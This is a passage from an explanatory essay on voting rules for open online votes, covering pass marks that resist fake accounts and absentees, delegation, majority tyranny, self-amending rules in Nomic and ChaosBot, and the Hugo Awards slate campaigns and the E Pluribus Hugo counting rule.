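Suppose there are 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are fake and 300 belong to real voters who are absent. The other 600 belong to active real voters, so there are 700 ballots. A majority of all 900 real voters is at least 451. Since the fakes can add 100 yes votes, a safe rule must require more than 550 yes votes, or 78.6% of the ballots. For liveness, the 600 active real voters must be able to pass a proposal when all 100 fakes vote no, so the pass mark must be below 600/700, or 85.7%. Requiring more than 80% of the ballots meets both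 conditions. If the fakes vote no, a proposal then needs 561 of the 600 active real votes.

The same steps with letters give the range of pass marks that work:

(1 + σ) / (2(1 − μ)) ≤ pass mark < (1 − σ − μ) / (1 − μ)

The range contains a number only if (1 + σ)/2 is less than 1 − σ − μ, which simplifies to

3σ + 2μ < 1

| Fake share | Absent share | 3σ + 2μ | Pass marks that work |
|---|---|---|---|
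| 10% | 0 | 0.3 | 55% to 90% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.9 | 78.6% to 85.7% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.95 | 87.5% to 91.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | None |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | None |

(Meir and colleagues give 20% fakes with 20% absentees as a case that works, but it lies exactly on the boundary, which their theorem excludes.)

*Reality-aware Sybil-Resilient Voting* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2018), an early version of the theory, proposed allowing for absentees either by raising the pass mark as turnout falls or by counting every uncast vote for the status quo. In the example with 300 absentees, both methods require more than 550 yes votes, which is in effect an approval quorum of 55% of all accounts. A site that states the rule this way doesn't have to predict turnout, because the rule is safe at any turnout. It is live only if enough real people vote.

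A site can also settle for less than full safety. With 20% fakes and 30% absentees, 3σ + 2μ is 1.2, so no pass mark gives both guarantees. A 70% pass mark is still live. With 1,000 accounts, 700 cast ballots, and a proposal needs more than 490 yes votes to pass. At most 200 of those are fake, so more than 290 of the 800 real voters must support it. In the worst case, a proposal could pass with 37% real support, but not with 30%. Meir and colleagues define a scale of partial safety along these lines, so that organisers can choose how large a violation to accept.

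### Why no cleverer rule does better

The limit applies to any rule, even a complicated one, that can't tell real ballots from fake ones. This is because two very different situations can produce identical ballots.

Suppose 1,000 accounts include 200 fakes and 250 absentees, so that 3σ + 2μ = 1.1. If all 550 active real voters vote yes and the fakes vote no, liveness requires the proposal to pass with 550 votes to 200. In another case, the fakes and 350 real voters vote yes, 200 real voters vote no, and the 250 absentees oppose the proposal without voting. The count is again 550 to 200, but real voters oppose the proposal 450 to 350, so safety requires it to fail. Because the counts are identical, no rule can satisfy both requirements.

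In general, real supporters make up a share 1 − 2σ − μ in the second situation, and real opponents make up σ + μ. The opponents are at least as numerous when 3σ + 2μ ≥ 1, which is exactly where the virtual-vote rule stops working. No other rule can therefore do better under these assumptions.

### Very low turnout

If 90% of all accounts belong to absentees, 2μ alone is 1.8, and the condition fails even with no fakes. The ballots of the other 10% can't prove what a majority wants if the absentees may all disagree with them. Most open votes and some official ones have similarly low turnout. *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* (Meir, 2025) lists typical turnout of 1% to 14% in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money.

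The picture changes if the real people who vote are a random sample of all real people. Absentees then hold roughly the same views as voters, and the site can ignore them. Only the fake share of the ballots cast matters:

s = σ / (1 − μ)

The calculation for full turnout then applies with s in place of σ. The pass mark has to be at least (1 + s)/2 and below 1 − s, which is possible only if s is under one third. In terms of all accounts, the condition is

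3σ + μ < 1

Suppose 10,000 accounts include 9,000 absentees, 800 real voters and 200 fakes. The fakes are only 2% of accounts, but they are 20% of ballots because they all vote. Any pass mark of at least 60% but below 80% works. If 400 of the 1,000 ballots were fake, no pass mark would work. When 90% of accounts don't vote, a site can tolerate fakes only up to 3.3% of its accounts.

When real people take part at random, a rule is safe only with high probability, because those who vote may by chance be unrepresentative. Suppose 45% of real people support a proposal, 20% of the ballots are fake and vote yes, and the pass mark is 60%. The proposal passes if more than half the real ballots favour it. That happens about 0.2% of the time with 800 real ballots, but about 16% of the time with 80. A vote with few real ballots therefore needs a higher pass mark to allow for chance.

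### Are the people who vote a random sample?

The people who vote are usually not a representative sample of those who could. Meir cites evidence that some age, racial and economic groups vote in participatory budgeting at substantially higher rates than others. On American company boards, where turnout is about 73%, researchers estimate that more than 3% of decisions would have gone the other way if everybody had voted. But a study of Swiss referendums concluded that higher turnout would probably not have changed the results. Unequal turnout distorts a result only if the groups that vote less also hold different opinions.

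In open votes, turnout often depends on what people think of the proposal. People who follow a link to a funny proposal arrive because they like it, and a turnout quorum gives a proposal's opponents a reason not to vote. If 40% of real people support a proposal and are twice as likely to vote as the other 60%, they cast 57% of the real ballots.

A higher pass mark can make up for a limited difference in turnout. If supporters are at most k times as likely to vote as opponents, a proposal with exactly half of all real people behind it gets k/(k + 1) of the real ballots. Adding the fakes gives the lowest safe pass mark:

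s + (1 − s) × k/(k + 1)

With s = 0.2 and k = 2, this is 73.3%, still under the liveness limit of 80%. At k = 3 it reaches 80%, and no pass mark works. In general, k has to be below 1/s − 2. A vote with 10% fake ballots can therefore withstand supporters who are almost eight times as likely to vote as opponents, while one with 30% can withstand only about 1.3 times. Removing fake ballots lets a site tolerate more unequal turnout.

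Organisers can make the random-sample assumption more realistic by inviting randomly chosen people to vote. Meir argues that people in a small sample have a stronger reason to vote, because each ballot is more likely to matter. But the smaller the sample, the more the result depends on chance. If 60% of the population prefers A, a sample of three picks B about 35% of the time, and a sample of 101 does so about 2% of the time.

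Sampling also reduces the advantage fakes get from always voting. If a site has 10,000 accounts, 2% of them fake, and invites 1,000 to vote, about 20 of those invited will be fake. If everyone invited votes, the fakes cast 2% of the ballots instead of 20%. If only a tenth of the real people respond, the fakes' share rises to 17%.

### Estimating the number of fakes

A site needs an estimate of σ or s to choose a pass mark. Shahaf and colleagues suggest drawing voters at random, inspecting their profiles and adding a margin for error. If inspectors check 100 ballots and find 10 fakes, the true share could plausibly be as high as 16%, so a cautious site would set the pass mark at 58% instead of 55%.

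Overestimating the share of fake ballots never endangers safety, but it makes change harder. Suppose 10% of ballots are fake and the site assumes 30%, which sets the pass mark at 65%. If all the fake ballots go against a proposal, it needs support from 72% of the real voters, compared with 61% if the estimate were correct.

Underestimating the share of fake votes is more dangerous than overestimating it, and more likely, because inspectors overlook good fakes. If they recognise only half of them, they will report 10% when the true share is 20%. The site then sets a pass mark of 55%, and the fakes can carry a proposal that only 44% of the real voters support. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the inspectors keep making the same mistake. For example, inspectors who only glance at profiles would probably miss the longer-lived accounts in fake-star campaigns on GitHub.

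The share of fake votes also changes from one vote to the next. A sample from last month's vote on a colour scheme is a poor guide to next month's vote on a treasury, for which somebody may buy a thousand accounts. A site could deal with this by inspecting ballots after each vote closes, provided it has published the formula for the pass mark beforehand.

The theorems don't stop an attacker's fake ballots from reaching one third of the votes. If 1,000 real people vote, 500 fake ballots are enough to block any proposal. At 50 cents an account, they cost €250. The approach therefore still depends on defences that make accounts expensive, but a site can use it to work out how effective those defences have to be.

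The share of absent voters is easier to measure when the organiser keeps a list of eligible voters. An open vote has no such list, so it can use only the version for random participation, which depends on the ballots cast.

### Is the status quo harmless?

Shapiro and Talmon (2017), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that every vote should include the status quo, because organisers who leave it out have in effect vetoed it. In one of their examples, four of nine voters like C best, three A and two B, and all nine rank the status quo second. C wins if each voter casts one vote, although five of the nine would rather keep the status quo. OpenChaos had this fault because it merged something every week.

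A rule can put the status quo on the ballot without assuming that it does no harm. The definition of safety does assume this, because it never counts keeping things as they are as a mistake. But if a website has a security hole, rejecting the repair may be the worst outcome, and an attacker who wants the hole left open needs only enough fake votes to block the repair. Shapiro and Talmon themselves stress that the status quo changes with outside events. For example, a program that nobody edits can stop working when the software around it changes.

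A high pass mark also protects mistakes. If a harmful change passes an 80% mark, perhaps because the site underestimated the number of fake votes, it becomes the status quo, and a proposal to reverse it fails even with 75% of the vote. A site could reduce this risk by letting a simple majority restore the previous version for a few weeks after each change, but fake voters could then use the lower mark to undo good changes.

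The wording of the question matters too. If a proposal needs 60% to pass, "Should we keep the daily merge?" and "Should we end the daily merge?" can both fail on the same day, so whoever decides which option needs the 60% has considerable power.

### Handing absent votes to somebody else

Delegation can make up for low turnout, because an absentee's vote still counts if somebody else casts it. Meir and colleagues analysed a rule that gives each absentee's vote to the active voter with the closest opinion. On a yes-or-no question, this has the same effect as full turnout, as long as each side has at least one active voter. The limit on fakes is then one third of all accounts instead of one third of ballots.

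Delegation can greatly reduce the share of votes that fake accounts control. Suppose 10,000 accounts include 2,000 fakes, which all vote, and 8,000 real people, of whom 200 vote. Without delegation, the fakes cast 91% of the ballots. If the other 7,800 people delegate their votes to those 200, the fakes' share falls to 20%, too little to pass or block a proposal on their own under a 60% pass mark.

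They also proved a result for votes on a number, such as the days between merges, where the middle value wins. The rule adds virtual votes at the current value, equal to the fake share of all accounts. With delegation, the winning value is that of the active voter closest to the middle of the whole population, including the virtual votes. If the active real voters are a random sample, the rule is live, and safe with high probability, whenever fakes are under one third of accounts. The result depends on the number of real people who vote, even if they are a tiny fraction of the total. Fakes can attract delegated votes, but only by taking positions close to what the absentees want.

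The weak point is the assumption that votes go to the delegate with the closest opinion. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) argues that when everyone can see delegations as they form, people herd towards popular delegates, and the result becomes fragile if those delegates abstain. A fake account with a convincing profile could also collect votes from people who disagree with it.

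*Vote Delegation and Misbehavior* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider, 2021) models a vote in which most voters are well-meaning and the rest misbehave. The well-meaning voters may abstain or delegate because voting takes effort, while the misbehaving ones always vote. Voters can't see each other's preferences.

| Number of misbehaving voters | Ordinary voting with abstention | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
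| Low | Good result less likely than with delegation | Good result more likely |
| Intermediate | Good result | Fails with probability one |
| High | Fails | Fails |

Delegation can do harm when people who would have voted hand over their votes instead. In a direct vote, 200 well-meaning people beat 150 attackers. But if 100 of the 200 delegate to someone they can't judge, the attackers outnumber the remaining voters and probably collect most of the delegated votes as well.

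Delegation also led to poor results in an experiment Meir reports, because too many people delegated. The results were worse even than those of an experiment that let people abstain. Meir suggests giving each delegate a weight equal to the square root of their number of followers. One delegate with 25 followers would then have a weight of 5, while two with 12 followers each would have a combined weight of 6.9. This would reward people for finding a less popular delegate. On a site with free accounts, it would also reward delegates for dividing their followers among several identities, as any square-root weight does.

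## Majority tyranny and limits on what a vote may decide

The pass marks in the previous section protect a majority of real voters from fake ones, but they do not protect an outvoted minority from a real majority.

James Madison, in *Federalist 10*, an essay urging New York to ratify the US Constitution, defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. Other citizens can outvote a minority faction, but a majority faction wins the vote. Madison concluded that a "pure democracy", in which a small body of citizens meets and governs in person, has no cure for this.

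Madison's remedy was elected representatives and a large country. A large country has more competing interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing others, and people who do share one have more trouble finding each other and acting together. That last obstacle is weak online, where one link on Hacker News brought hundreds of strangers to OpenChaos within days. *Federalist 51*, written by Madison (or possibly Alexander Hamilton) and reprinted in UCF's *Reference Materials*, also considers a power independent of the majority, such as a hereditary ruler. According to the essay, such a power may side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone.

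Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, asked why people who would never trust one man with absolute power should trust a majority with it. In the United States of the 1830s, a person wronged by the majority had nowhere to turn, because the legislature, the executive, the juries and public opinion all represented the same majority. Tocqueville claimed only that there was no sure barrier against such abuses, not that they were frequent.

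Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), added that society can enforce its opinions without passing any law, and that this pressure "leaves fewer means of escape" than many kinds of political oppression. Tocqueville had already described a writer who offends majority opinion and keeps every legal right but loses career and friends. Votes can apply this pressure on a site where they are public or build reputation. For example, users of the Effective Altruism Forum downvoted the old posts of somebody whose views they disliked.

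### What people mean by majority tyranny

"Majority tyranny" covers several complaints, which call for different remedies. One is that a majority violates someone's rights. If a site's members vote 990 to 10 to publish one user's home address, the decision is wrong whatever the margin, and a better way of counting votes would not help.

Another complaint is that a majority with little at stake overrides a minority with a great deal at stake. This is the intensity problem.

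People also complain when the same majority wins every time. Suppose 100 people vote on ten proposals and each vote ends 60 to 40. If the same 60 people win throughout, the other 40 lose all ten votes. If the majority is instead a random 60 people each time, each person wins six votes on average, and the chance that a given person loses all ten is about 1 in 10,000. The tallies are identical in both cases, so nobody can detect a permanent minority from them alone. Tocqueville thought that Americans accepted majority rule because every party hoped to benefit from it one day. People who could join the majority only by giving up the thing in dispute have no such hope.

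### Sixty people who gain a little and forty who lose a lot

Suppose a proposal would give 60 people a benefit of 1 each and cost 40 people 3 each. It passes by 60 to 40, and the group as a whole is worse off:

60 × 1 − 40 × 3 = −60

A two-thirds pass mark would stop this proposal, but it would also stop one that gives 60 people a benefit of 3 each and 40 people a loss of 1 each, for a net gain of 140. Both proposals produce the same ballots, so no rule that counts only yes and no votes can pass one and reject the other.

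The losers could pay the winners to vote no. If each of the 40 paid 2.25, each of the 60 would receive 1.5, and everybody would be better off than if the proposal passed. But once people expect such payments, they have a reason to propose harmful changes and collect money for dropping them.

The effort of voting can also reveal how much people care. If only 30 of the 60 supporters vote but 36 of the 40 opponents do, the proposal fails by 36 to 30. One-click voting weakens this effect because it takes so little effort.

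In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl examined the problem of an apathetic majority facing an intense minority. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on the book, he found that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate solves it. The Senate, for example, gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they care more about the question. Dahl concluded that "no solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules".

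Dahl argues that basic values shared by most citizens and politicians protect minorities by ruling out the worst options before anybody votes. A project's regular contributors may have a similar consensus about the project, but several hundred people who just arrived through a link probably don't.

The calculation above also assumes that one person's loss of 3 is three times another's gain of 1. In a reply to the book, Douglas Morgan of Northwestern University noted that Dahl himself admitted to being perplexed about the basis for such judgments. People can say how strongly they feel, but nobody can check whether two people's scales match.

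Even with a common scale, voters would have reason to exaggerate. If a site asked everyone to rate their stake from 1 to 10 and added up the ratings, the 60 supporters and the 40 opponents would all enter 10. The proposal would then pass by 600 to 400, just as it would under majority rule. Quadratic voting is one attempt to make voters give something up when they exaggerate.

These objections are weaker when the difference in stakes is extreme. A new menu that locks blind users out of a site clearly matters more to them than its looks matter to everyone else, even without an exact way to measure the difference. A community can write a rule for such cases in advance, which makes them a question of rights rather than of how strongly each side feels.

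### The case for letting the majority win

Defenders of majority rule reply that every veto gives some minority the power to rule. If 40 people can block whatever the other 60 want, all 100 live under the preferences of the 40. Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), a review of the same book, reports that Dahl considered tyranny by minorities the likelier danger, because the minorities that political systems protect are usually the rich and powerful. His evidence included American courts, which had reduced liberties in most civil rights cases up to that time. The most famous example is the Supreme Court's Dred Scott decision of 1857, which denied citizenship to Black Americans.

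A veto also helps only minorities that want to keep things as they are. Suppose a change would benefit 40 blind users by 3 points each and leave the other 60 members worse off by 1 point each. The change would bring a net benefit of 60 points, but it fails under majority rule, and a higher pass mark or a right of veto makes it no easier to pass.

This is a strong argument against general vetoes. It is weaker against a rule that takes one narrow subject off the ballot, since a ban on publishing home addresses, for example, gives nobody power over anything else. But somebody still has to decide what the ban covers, and that person gains some of the power it took from the voters.

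Mill looked for protection from majority tyranny in the design of elections. *Tyranny of the Majority*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the reforms he supported in 1861: educational qualifications, proportional representation, extra votes for some people, and an open ballot. The open ballot fits badly with his worry about social pressure, because it shows neighbours and employers how each person voted.

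### Nomic and the paradox of self-amendment

None of these limits lasts if voters can vote it away. The philosopher Peter Suber invented the game Nomic in 1982 to explore this problem. Players take turns proposing changes to the rules, and everyone votes on them. Some of the starting rules are "mutable", and after two rounds of play a simple majority can change them. Others are "immutable", and players must vote unanimously to make one of these mutable before they can change it. If the rules ever make further play impossible, the first player who can't complete a turn wins.

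One immutable rule sets the unanimity requirement itself. Otherwise, a majority could repeal the requirement and then change whatever it had protected.

Suber's book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* deals with a puzzle about rules of this kind. Suppose a constitution permits changes only by a two-thirds vote, and two thirds vote to require only a simple majority from now on. The argument for the new rule goes like this:

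1. A change is valid only if two thirds approve it.
2. Two thirds have approved the rule that a simple majority is enough.
3. Therefore a change is valid if a simple majority approves it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, on which it depends. The legal philosopher Alf Ross concluded from this that an amendment rule cannot logically be used to amend itself. A common answer is to add dates, so that the old rule applies until the vote and the new one afterwards. Suber argued that legal systems change their amendment rules all the time, and that such changes are valid because people accept them, whether or not they are logically consistent.

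In software, timing determines which counting rules apply. The program running on Sunday counts Sunday's votes, and if it merges a change to its counting code, the new version counts the next ones. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) asked whether OpenChaos was a kind of computer-assisted Nomic, and another mentioned PerlNomic, an earlier version of the game that runs on program code. A third noted that the leading proposals were narrow, since most adjusted the voting or made the site more efficient.

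### ChaosBot's rulers

Voters could do almost anything to ChaosBot, the self-merging GitHub program, because it had full control of its server. It began in May 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. After each merge it updated and restarted itself. Its documentation listed several possible futures, including becoming malicious and "Break itself and die".

Voting was casual. A comment containing an approving emoji, such as a heart or a flame, counted as a yes, and the proposal's author counted as a yes by default. The documentation also has a short list of the systems that have governed the project:

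| Who ruled | How that came about |
|---|---|
| Democracy | The starting point |
| Anarchy | Proposal 48 |
| Democracy | The anarchy code crashed the server, and its removal restored the vote |
| PlasmaPower, a single user | Proposal 138 |
| Democracy | PlasmaPower gave up control in proposal 153 |

Voters twice chose to stop governing by vote, once for anarchy and once for one-person rule by PlasmaPower. Neither regime ended through an ordinary vote against it. A crash ended the anarchy, and PlasmaPower chose to end the one-person rule. That reign was probably short, because people opened at most 14 other proposals and bug reports between proposals 138 and 153. GitHub numbers both in a single sequence.

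The voters never had complete control, because whoever ran the server could restart the program by hand and did so after each of its nine breakdowns. The case is therefore weak evidence of what happens when nobody outside the vote can intervene. Voters may also have installed a ruler partly because it was funny and they could count on somebody to repair the damage.

### Voting rules that survive a vote

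In *Choosing How to Choose*, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004) worked out which voting rules a group would keep if it could vote to change them. In their model, a rule is the number of yes votes, s, that a change needs out of n voters. Each voter knows how likely they are to favour future proposals, but not what those proposals will be, and wants a rule that gives them their way as often as possible. A rule is self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than s voters would prefer the alternative.

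If all voters are equally likely to favour change and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. This holds even if each voter expects to oppose 99% of proposals. No matter how a future vote divides the group, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side, so they all want the larger side to win.

When voters differ in how often they expect to favour proposals, there may be no self-stable rule. In one example with five voters, three expect to favour half of all proposals, one expects to favour 3 in 8, and one expects to favour 3 in 16. The voters who expect to oppose more proposals want a higher pass mark.

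| Yes votes needed | How many want a change | What they would change it to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | A higher number |
| 2 | The two more sceptical voters | 3 |
| 3 | The other three voters | 2 |
| 4 | Everyone except the most sceptical | 3 |
| 5 | All five | A lower number |

Under each rule, enough people want to replace it that the group could switch between 2 and 3 for ever. Cutting the requirement from 3 to 2 raises each supporter's chance of getting their way by only 0.2 percentage points, but lowers the chances of the other two voters by 11 and 25 points. A vote on the voting rule can therefore have an intensity problem too.

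A voting rule is more stable when changing it takes more votes than passing an ordinary proposal. Barberà and Jackson proved that simple majority for ordinary proposals combined with unanimity for changes to the voting rule is always self-stable, meaning the group would not vote to change the rule, because someone always opposes raising the number of votes needed to pass a proposal and someone always opposes lowering it. Requiring two thirds to change the rule doesn't guarantee this. If 11 of 16 voters expect to favour 99% of proposals and the other five expect to favour 1%, the 11 would prefer that six yes votes be enough to pass any proposal, and they can change the rule because they make up just over two thirds of the group.

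In California, by contrast, school bonds needed a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority could amend that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55%. It passed with 53.4%, too little to approve a bond under either threshold.

The model assumes a fixed group of voters, but the voters in an open vote change, so a rule that suits the regulars may not suit those who turn up later. Requiring unanimity is also unworkable where anybody can open an account, because one objector could permanently block any change to the rules.

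### Limits in use

| Limit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protected rules | Nomic's immutable rules | Somebody has to interpret them |
| Higher pass mark for rule changes | The US Senate, where changing a standing rule takes 67 votes out of 100 | It protects bad rules as well as good ones |
| Delay | GitConsensus's wait after the latest edit | A lasting majority can simply wait |
| Maintainer veto | A binding no vote at the Apache Software Foundation | The maintainers become the minority that rules |
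| Automatic tests | The build requirement at OpenChaos | They catch broken code, not unfair or harmful code |
| Leaving with a copy | Any open-source project | Users, money and the project's name stay behind |

In 2013 and 2017, simple majorities in the Senate lowered the number of votes needed to end debate on nominations by voting to reinterpret the existing rule, without amending its text. A program applies its rules more literally, but someone who controls the server can also change how a rule works without amending its text.

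A delay works best against a temporary crowd. Suppose 1,000 visitors vote to change a project's rules and 200 regulars vote against. If the change needs a second vote a month later and only a tenth of the visitors return, it fails by 200 to 100. A delay doesn't protect a permanent minority, since the same majority will be there for the second vote.

Tests restrain voters only if they run where voters can't rewrite them, as OpenChaos's build requirement does. ChaosBot merged its anarchy proposal, and the broken code caused a crash. A test for crashes would have passed a working version of the proposal.

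### Leaving with a copy

People who lose a vote in an open-source project can also copy its code and start a rival version, known as a fork. The chapter "Social and Political Infrastructure" in *Producing OSS*, a handbook on running open-source projects, compares the project's leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy the whole territory and move to the copy. The leader therefore has to compromise. Forks are rare because they usually harm everybody, and fear of that harm is what makes the threat effective.

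This threat protects large minorities better than small ones. Suppose a project with 100 members is worth 1 to each of them, and a fork is worth 1/100 to each of its members for every person who joins it. If 40 people leave together, each gives up 0.6, so leaving makes sense only if a decision has reduced the project's value to them by more than that. Ten people would each give up 0.9. A lone member would give up 0.99, so the majority could take away almost all of the project's value to that person before leaving made sense.

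A token holder who loses a vote over a treasury can copy the DAO's software but not its money, and someone whose reputation a crowd has damaged gains little from a copy of the site. GitHub fork counts are a poor measure of how many people have left a project. ChaosBot has 210 forks, but making one was a step in its instructions for proposing a change.

### From founders to communities

On GitHub, the person who creates a project controls it by default, so sharing power takes a deliberate step. Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe several well-known cases in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*. Debian, an operating system, began moving from its founder's leadership to annual elections in 1997. Django, a framework for building websites, replaced its single leader with a core team in 2014 and adopted a more inclusive technical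 board in 2020. The developers of the Python programming language drew on Django's example when they created an elected board. Linux has kept its founder in charge.

Unlike OpenChaos, none of these projects let strangers vote on every change. Debian and Python chose something closer to Madison's republic, in which voters elect people to make decisions. Elections make it harder for a sudden crowd to push through one bad change, though a permanent majority can still elect its own candidates every time.

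Noori and colleagues also compared the earliest and latest versions of the written governance rules of 637 GitHub projects. A program sorted the rules by who they covered, what they regulated, and whether they permitted or forbade it. The average number of role types rose from 3.5 to 4.0, and the average number of action types from 3.9 to 4.5. The share of rules concerning oversight bodies rose from 1.6% to 2.7%. Only the 279 projects with versions from different days provide evidence about change over time.

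Rules that permit something outnumbered rules that forbid something by about 40 to 1. Noori and colleagues attribute this partly to contributors being volunteers, who can leave if a project orders them around. The ratio probably understates how far the rules limit majorities. For example, "A rule change must have a two-thirds vote" does not contain the word "cannot", but it blocks a 60% majority just as a ban would. The study also covers only written rules, which maintainers may not follow.

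Communities whose members hold more power are not always more successful. Noori and colleagues cite research on game communities that run their own servers, which found that the most successful ones gave their administrators even more power.

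## Organised minorities in low-turnout votes

When most people stay away from an open vote or spread their votes over many options, a small group that turns up and votes alike can win, and the result can look like the opinion of the whole crowd. This differs from majority tyranny because most people wanted something else. Checking identities doesn't stop it, because the group can win without fake accounts.

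Low turnout makes it easier for an organised minority to change the result of a vote. Suppose 300 of a site's 10,000 members usually vote, and they oppose a proposal by 180 to 120. If 61 supporters who don't normally vote turn up together, the proposal passes by 181 to 180. Those 61 people are 0.6% of the members. If 6,000 members voted and split in the same proportions, supporters would need 1,201 extra votes.

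A long list of options has a similar effect even when everybody votes. Suppose 1,000 people each name five works for an award, and the five works with the most votes become finalists. If 200 of them follow a slate, a list of five works they have all agreed to name, each work on it gets 200 votes. The other 800 people cast 4,000 votes, but spread over 200 works that is only about 20 each, so one fifth of the voters choose all five finalists. If the other votes were spread perfectly evenly, 25 slate voters would be enough.

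Real votes are less even, since some works are more popular than others. The slate can still win when the field is much narrower. *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) gives an example in which 800 voters each name three works from a field of only 20. Those works might get between 80 and 160 votes each, all fewer than a slate with 200.

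### The Hugo Awards

The Hugo Awards for science fiction and fantasy date from 1953. Members of the yearly World Science Fiction Convention choose the winners in two rounds. Under the rules in force in 2015, members nominated works in each category, and the five with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists, and an instant-runoff count determined the winner by repeatedly dropping the finalist with the fewest first choices and passing its ballots to those voters' next choices.

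In 2013 the author Larry Correia encouraged his blog readers to register and vote for the Hugo Awards. His campaign, which became known as the Sad Puppies, claimed that the awards favoured political correctness. Correia published a slate in 2014, but only a few of its works became finalists and none won. In 2015 the author Brad Torgersen published the next Sad Puppies slate, and Theodore Beale, a writer and editor who blogs as Vox Day, published an overlapping one called the Rabid Puppies.

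This time slate works took all five places in seven of the 17 categories. In six others, every eligible work on the slates became a finalist. In the remaining four, which had full slates, only five works from outside the slates became finalists. Some finalists later withdrew or turned out to be ineligible, which let in a few more works from outside the slates.

The ballots for best novelette, a category for long short stories, show how a minority managed this. Of 1,044 voters, about 300 named more slate works than other works. Of the remaining 740 or so, only 24%, about 180 people, named any of the five most popular works outside the slates. The rest voted for works with no real chance.

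A slate also makes voting easier for people who haven't read the nominees, because they can copy a list from someone whose views they share. The other members could have organised a rival slate, but many feared this would turn the awards into a contest between ideologies.

In the final round, members could rank "No Award" above any finalist, and many ranked it above every slate work. No Award won five categories, as many as in all previous years combined. Works from outside the slates won 11. The only slate work to win was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which had more than twice as many nominations as most slate works and would almost certainly have been a finalist without the slates.

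The majority could reject the slates' choices by voting No Award, but it could not give an award to a work the slates had kept off the ballot. Kevin Standlee, who called No Award a "16-ton anvil", proposed further rule changes in *Three Possible Hugo Voting Alternatives*.

### How E Pluribus Hugo counts nominations

Fans worked out a new counting rule on the blog Making Light, where the security expert Bruce Schneier had started a discussion about voting systems. The discussion had run to a couple of thousand comments by the time Sutherland (2015) posted a draft in *Discussing Specific Changes to the Hugo Nomination Election*. Jameson Quinn, a statistician, had combined the main ideas into a single rule, which fans named E Pluribus Hugo ("out of many, a Hugo").

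Members still nominate up to five works, without ranking them. The count then works as follows:

1. Each ballot has one point, which it divides equally among the works it names that are still in the running.
2. The count finds the two works with the fewest points.
3. Of those two, it eliminates the one that fewer ballots name.
4. It repeats these steps until only the required number of finalists is left.

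When a work goes out, its share of each ballot's point passes to the other works on that ballot. Suppose 200 people follow a slate of five works. Among the other 800, 150 name A, 120 name B, 110 name C and 80 name D, and nobody names two of these. Their other votes go to works with about 20 votes each, which the count eliminates early. The slate would take all five places under the old rule, with 200 votes for each work. Under the new one, the last rounds look like this:

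| Works left | Points for each slate work | Two lowest on points | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | Two slate works | A slate work |
| 8 | 50 | Two slate works | A slate work |
| 7 | 67 | Two slate works | A slate work |
| 6 | 100 | D (80 points) and a slate work | D, with 80 ballots against 200 |

The finalists are A, B, C and two slate works. The slate's works knock one another out because they share the same 200 points. (In practice a few followers leave out a work or add another, which breaks the ties.)

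If the count used points alone, members would have a reason to name only their favourite, so that it kept their whole point. This is called bullet voting, and it would increase the slates' advantage by leaving even fewer votes for each of the other popular works. Under E Pluribus Hugo, bullet voting gives a work more points but no more ballots, and of the two works with the fewest points, the one on fewer ballots is eliminated. With six works left, a favourite in sixth place gains nothing by rising to fifth, because it is still compared with the same rival. It would have to rise to fourth to avoid the comparison.

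The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no rule of this kind can remove every reason to vote tactically. Quinn and Schneier argue that if a slate's followers and the other voters share no favourites, tactics can win the slate at most one extra place. Suppose the slate in the example has 270 followers. It still gets two places if they all name the same five works, but it gets three if they all name the same two, between 111 and 149 of them add the same third work, and none of them names any others. The third work then has few points, but it is on more ballots than C, so it knocks C out. The organisers would have to know C's support fairly accurately to find that range. Quinn and Schneier offer only an informal argument for the more realistic case in which the two sides share some favourites.

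### Tests on real ballots

The convention's organisers gave Quinn and Schneier the 2015 nomination ballots, with names removed. Under E Pluribus Hugo, there would have been one fewer slate finalist in six categories and two fewer in two others, and every category would have had at least one finalist from outside the slates. Schneier (2016) conceded in *Analyzing EPH* that this "doesn't seem like very much". Standlee wrote that the rule was not the "magic bullet" some had hoped for.

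The novelette category shows why the gain was small. Slate works would still have taken four of the five places, because 300 slate voters outnumbered the 180 others who had named a popular work. The rule limits a slate to roughly its share of the ballots that still count in the last rounds, and most of the majority's ballots no longer counted by then. Ordinary voters could have won one more place from the slates if about 200 more of them had voted, or if the existing ones had named four works each on average instead of 3.2.

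The researchers also added imaginary slate voters to the 2014 ballots in six categories. The table shows what share of all voters a perfectly disciplined slate needs to take three, four or five of the five places. The stricter version in the last column gives each of five surviving works on a ballot one ninth of a point instead of one fifth.

| Places taken | Old rule | E Pluribus Hugo | Stricter version |
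|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 26% | 35% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 49% |
| 5 | 19% | 54% | 66% |

Real slate voters are less disciplined. When the researchers copied how slate voters behaved in 2015, a slate needed 39% of voters to take all five places under the old rule and 69.5% under E Pluribus Hugo. These tests assume that everyone else would vote the same way under a new rule. The researchers also matched different spellings of titles by hand, and left out the television episode category because its entries were too inconsistent.

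The society that runs the awards approved the rule by 186 votes to 62 at its 2015 meeting, but rule changes also needed approval at the following year's meeting. The old rule still applied in 2016, so Beale's slate took most of the places again. According to Electowiki's *E Pluribus Hugo*, the new rule first applied in 2017.

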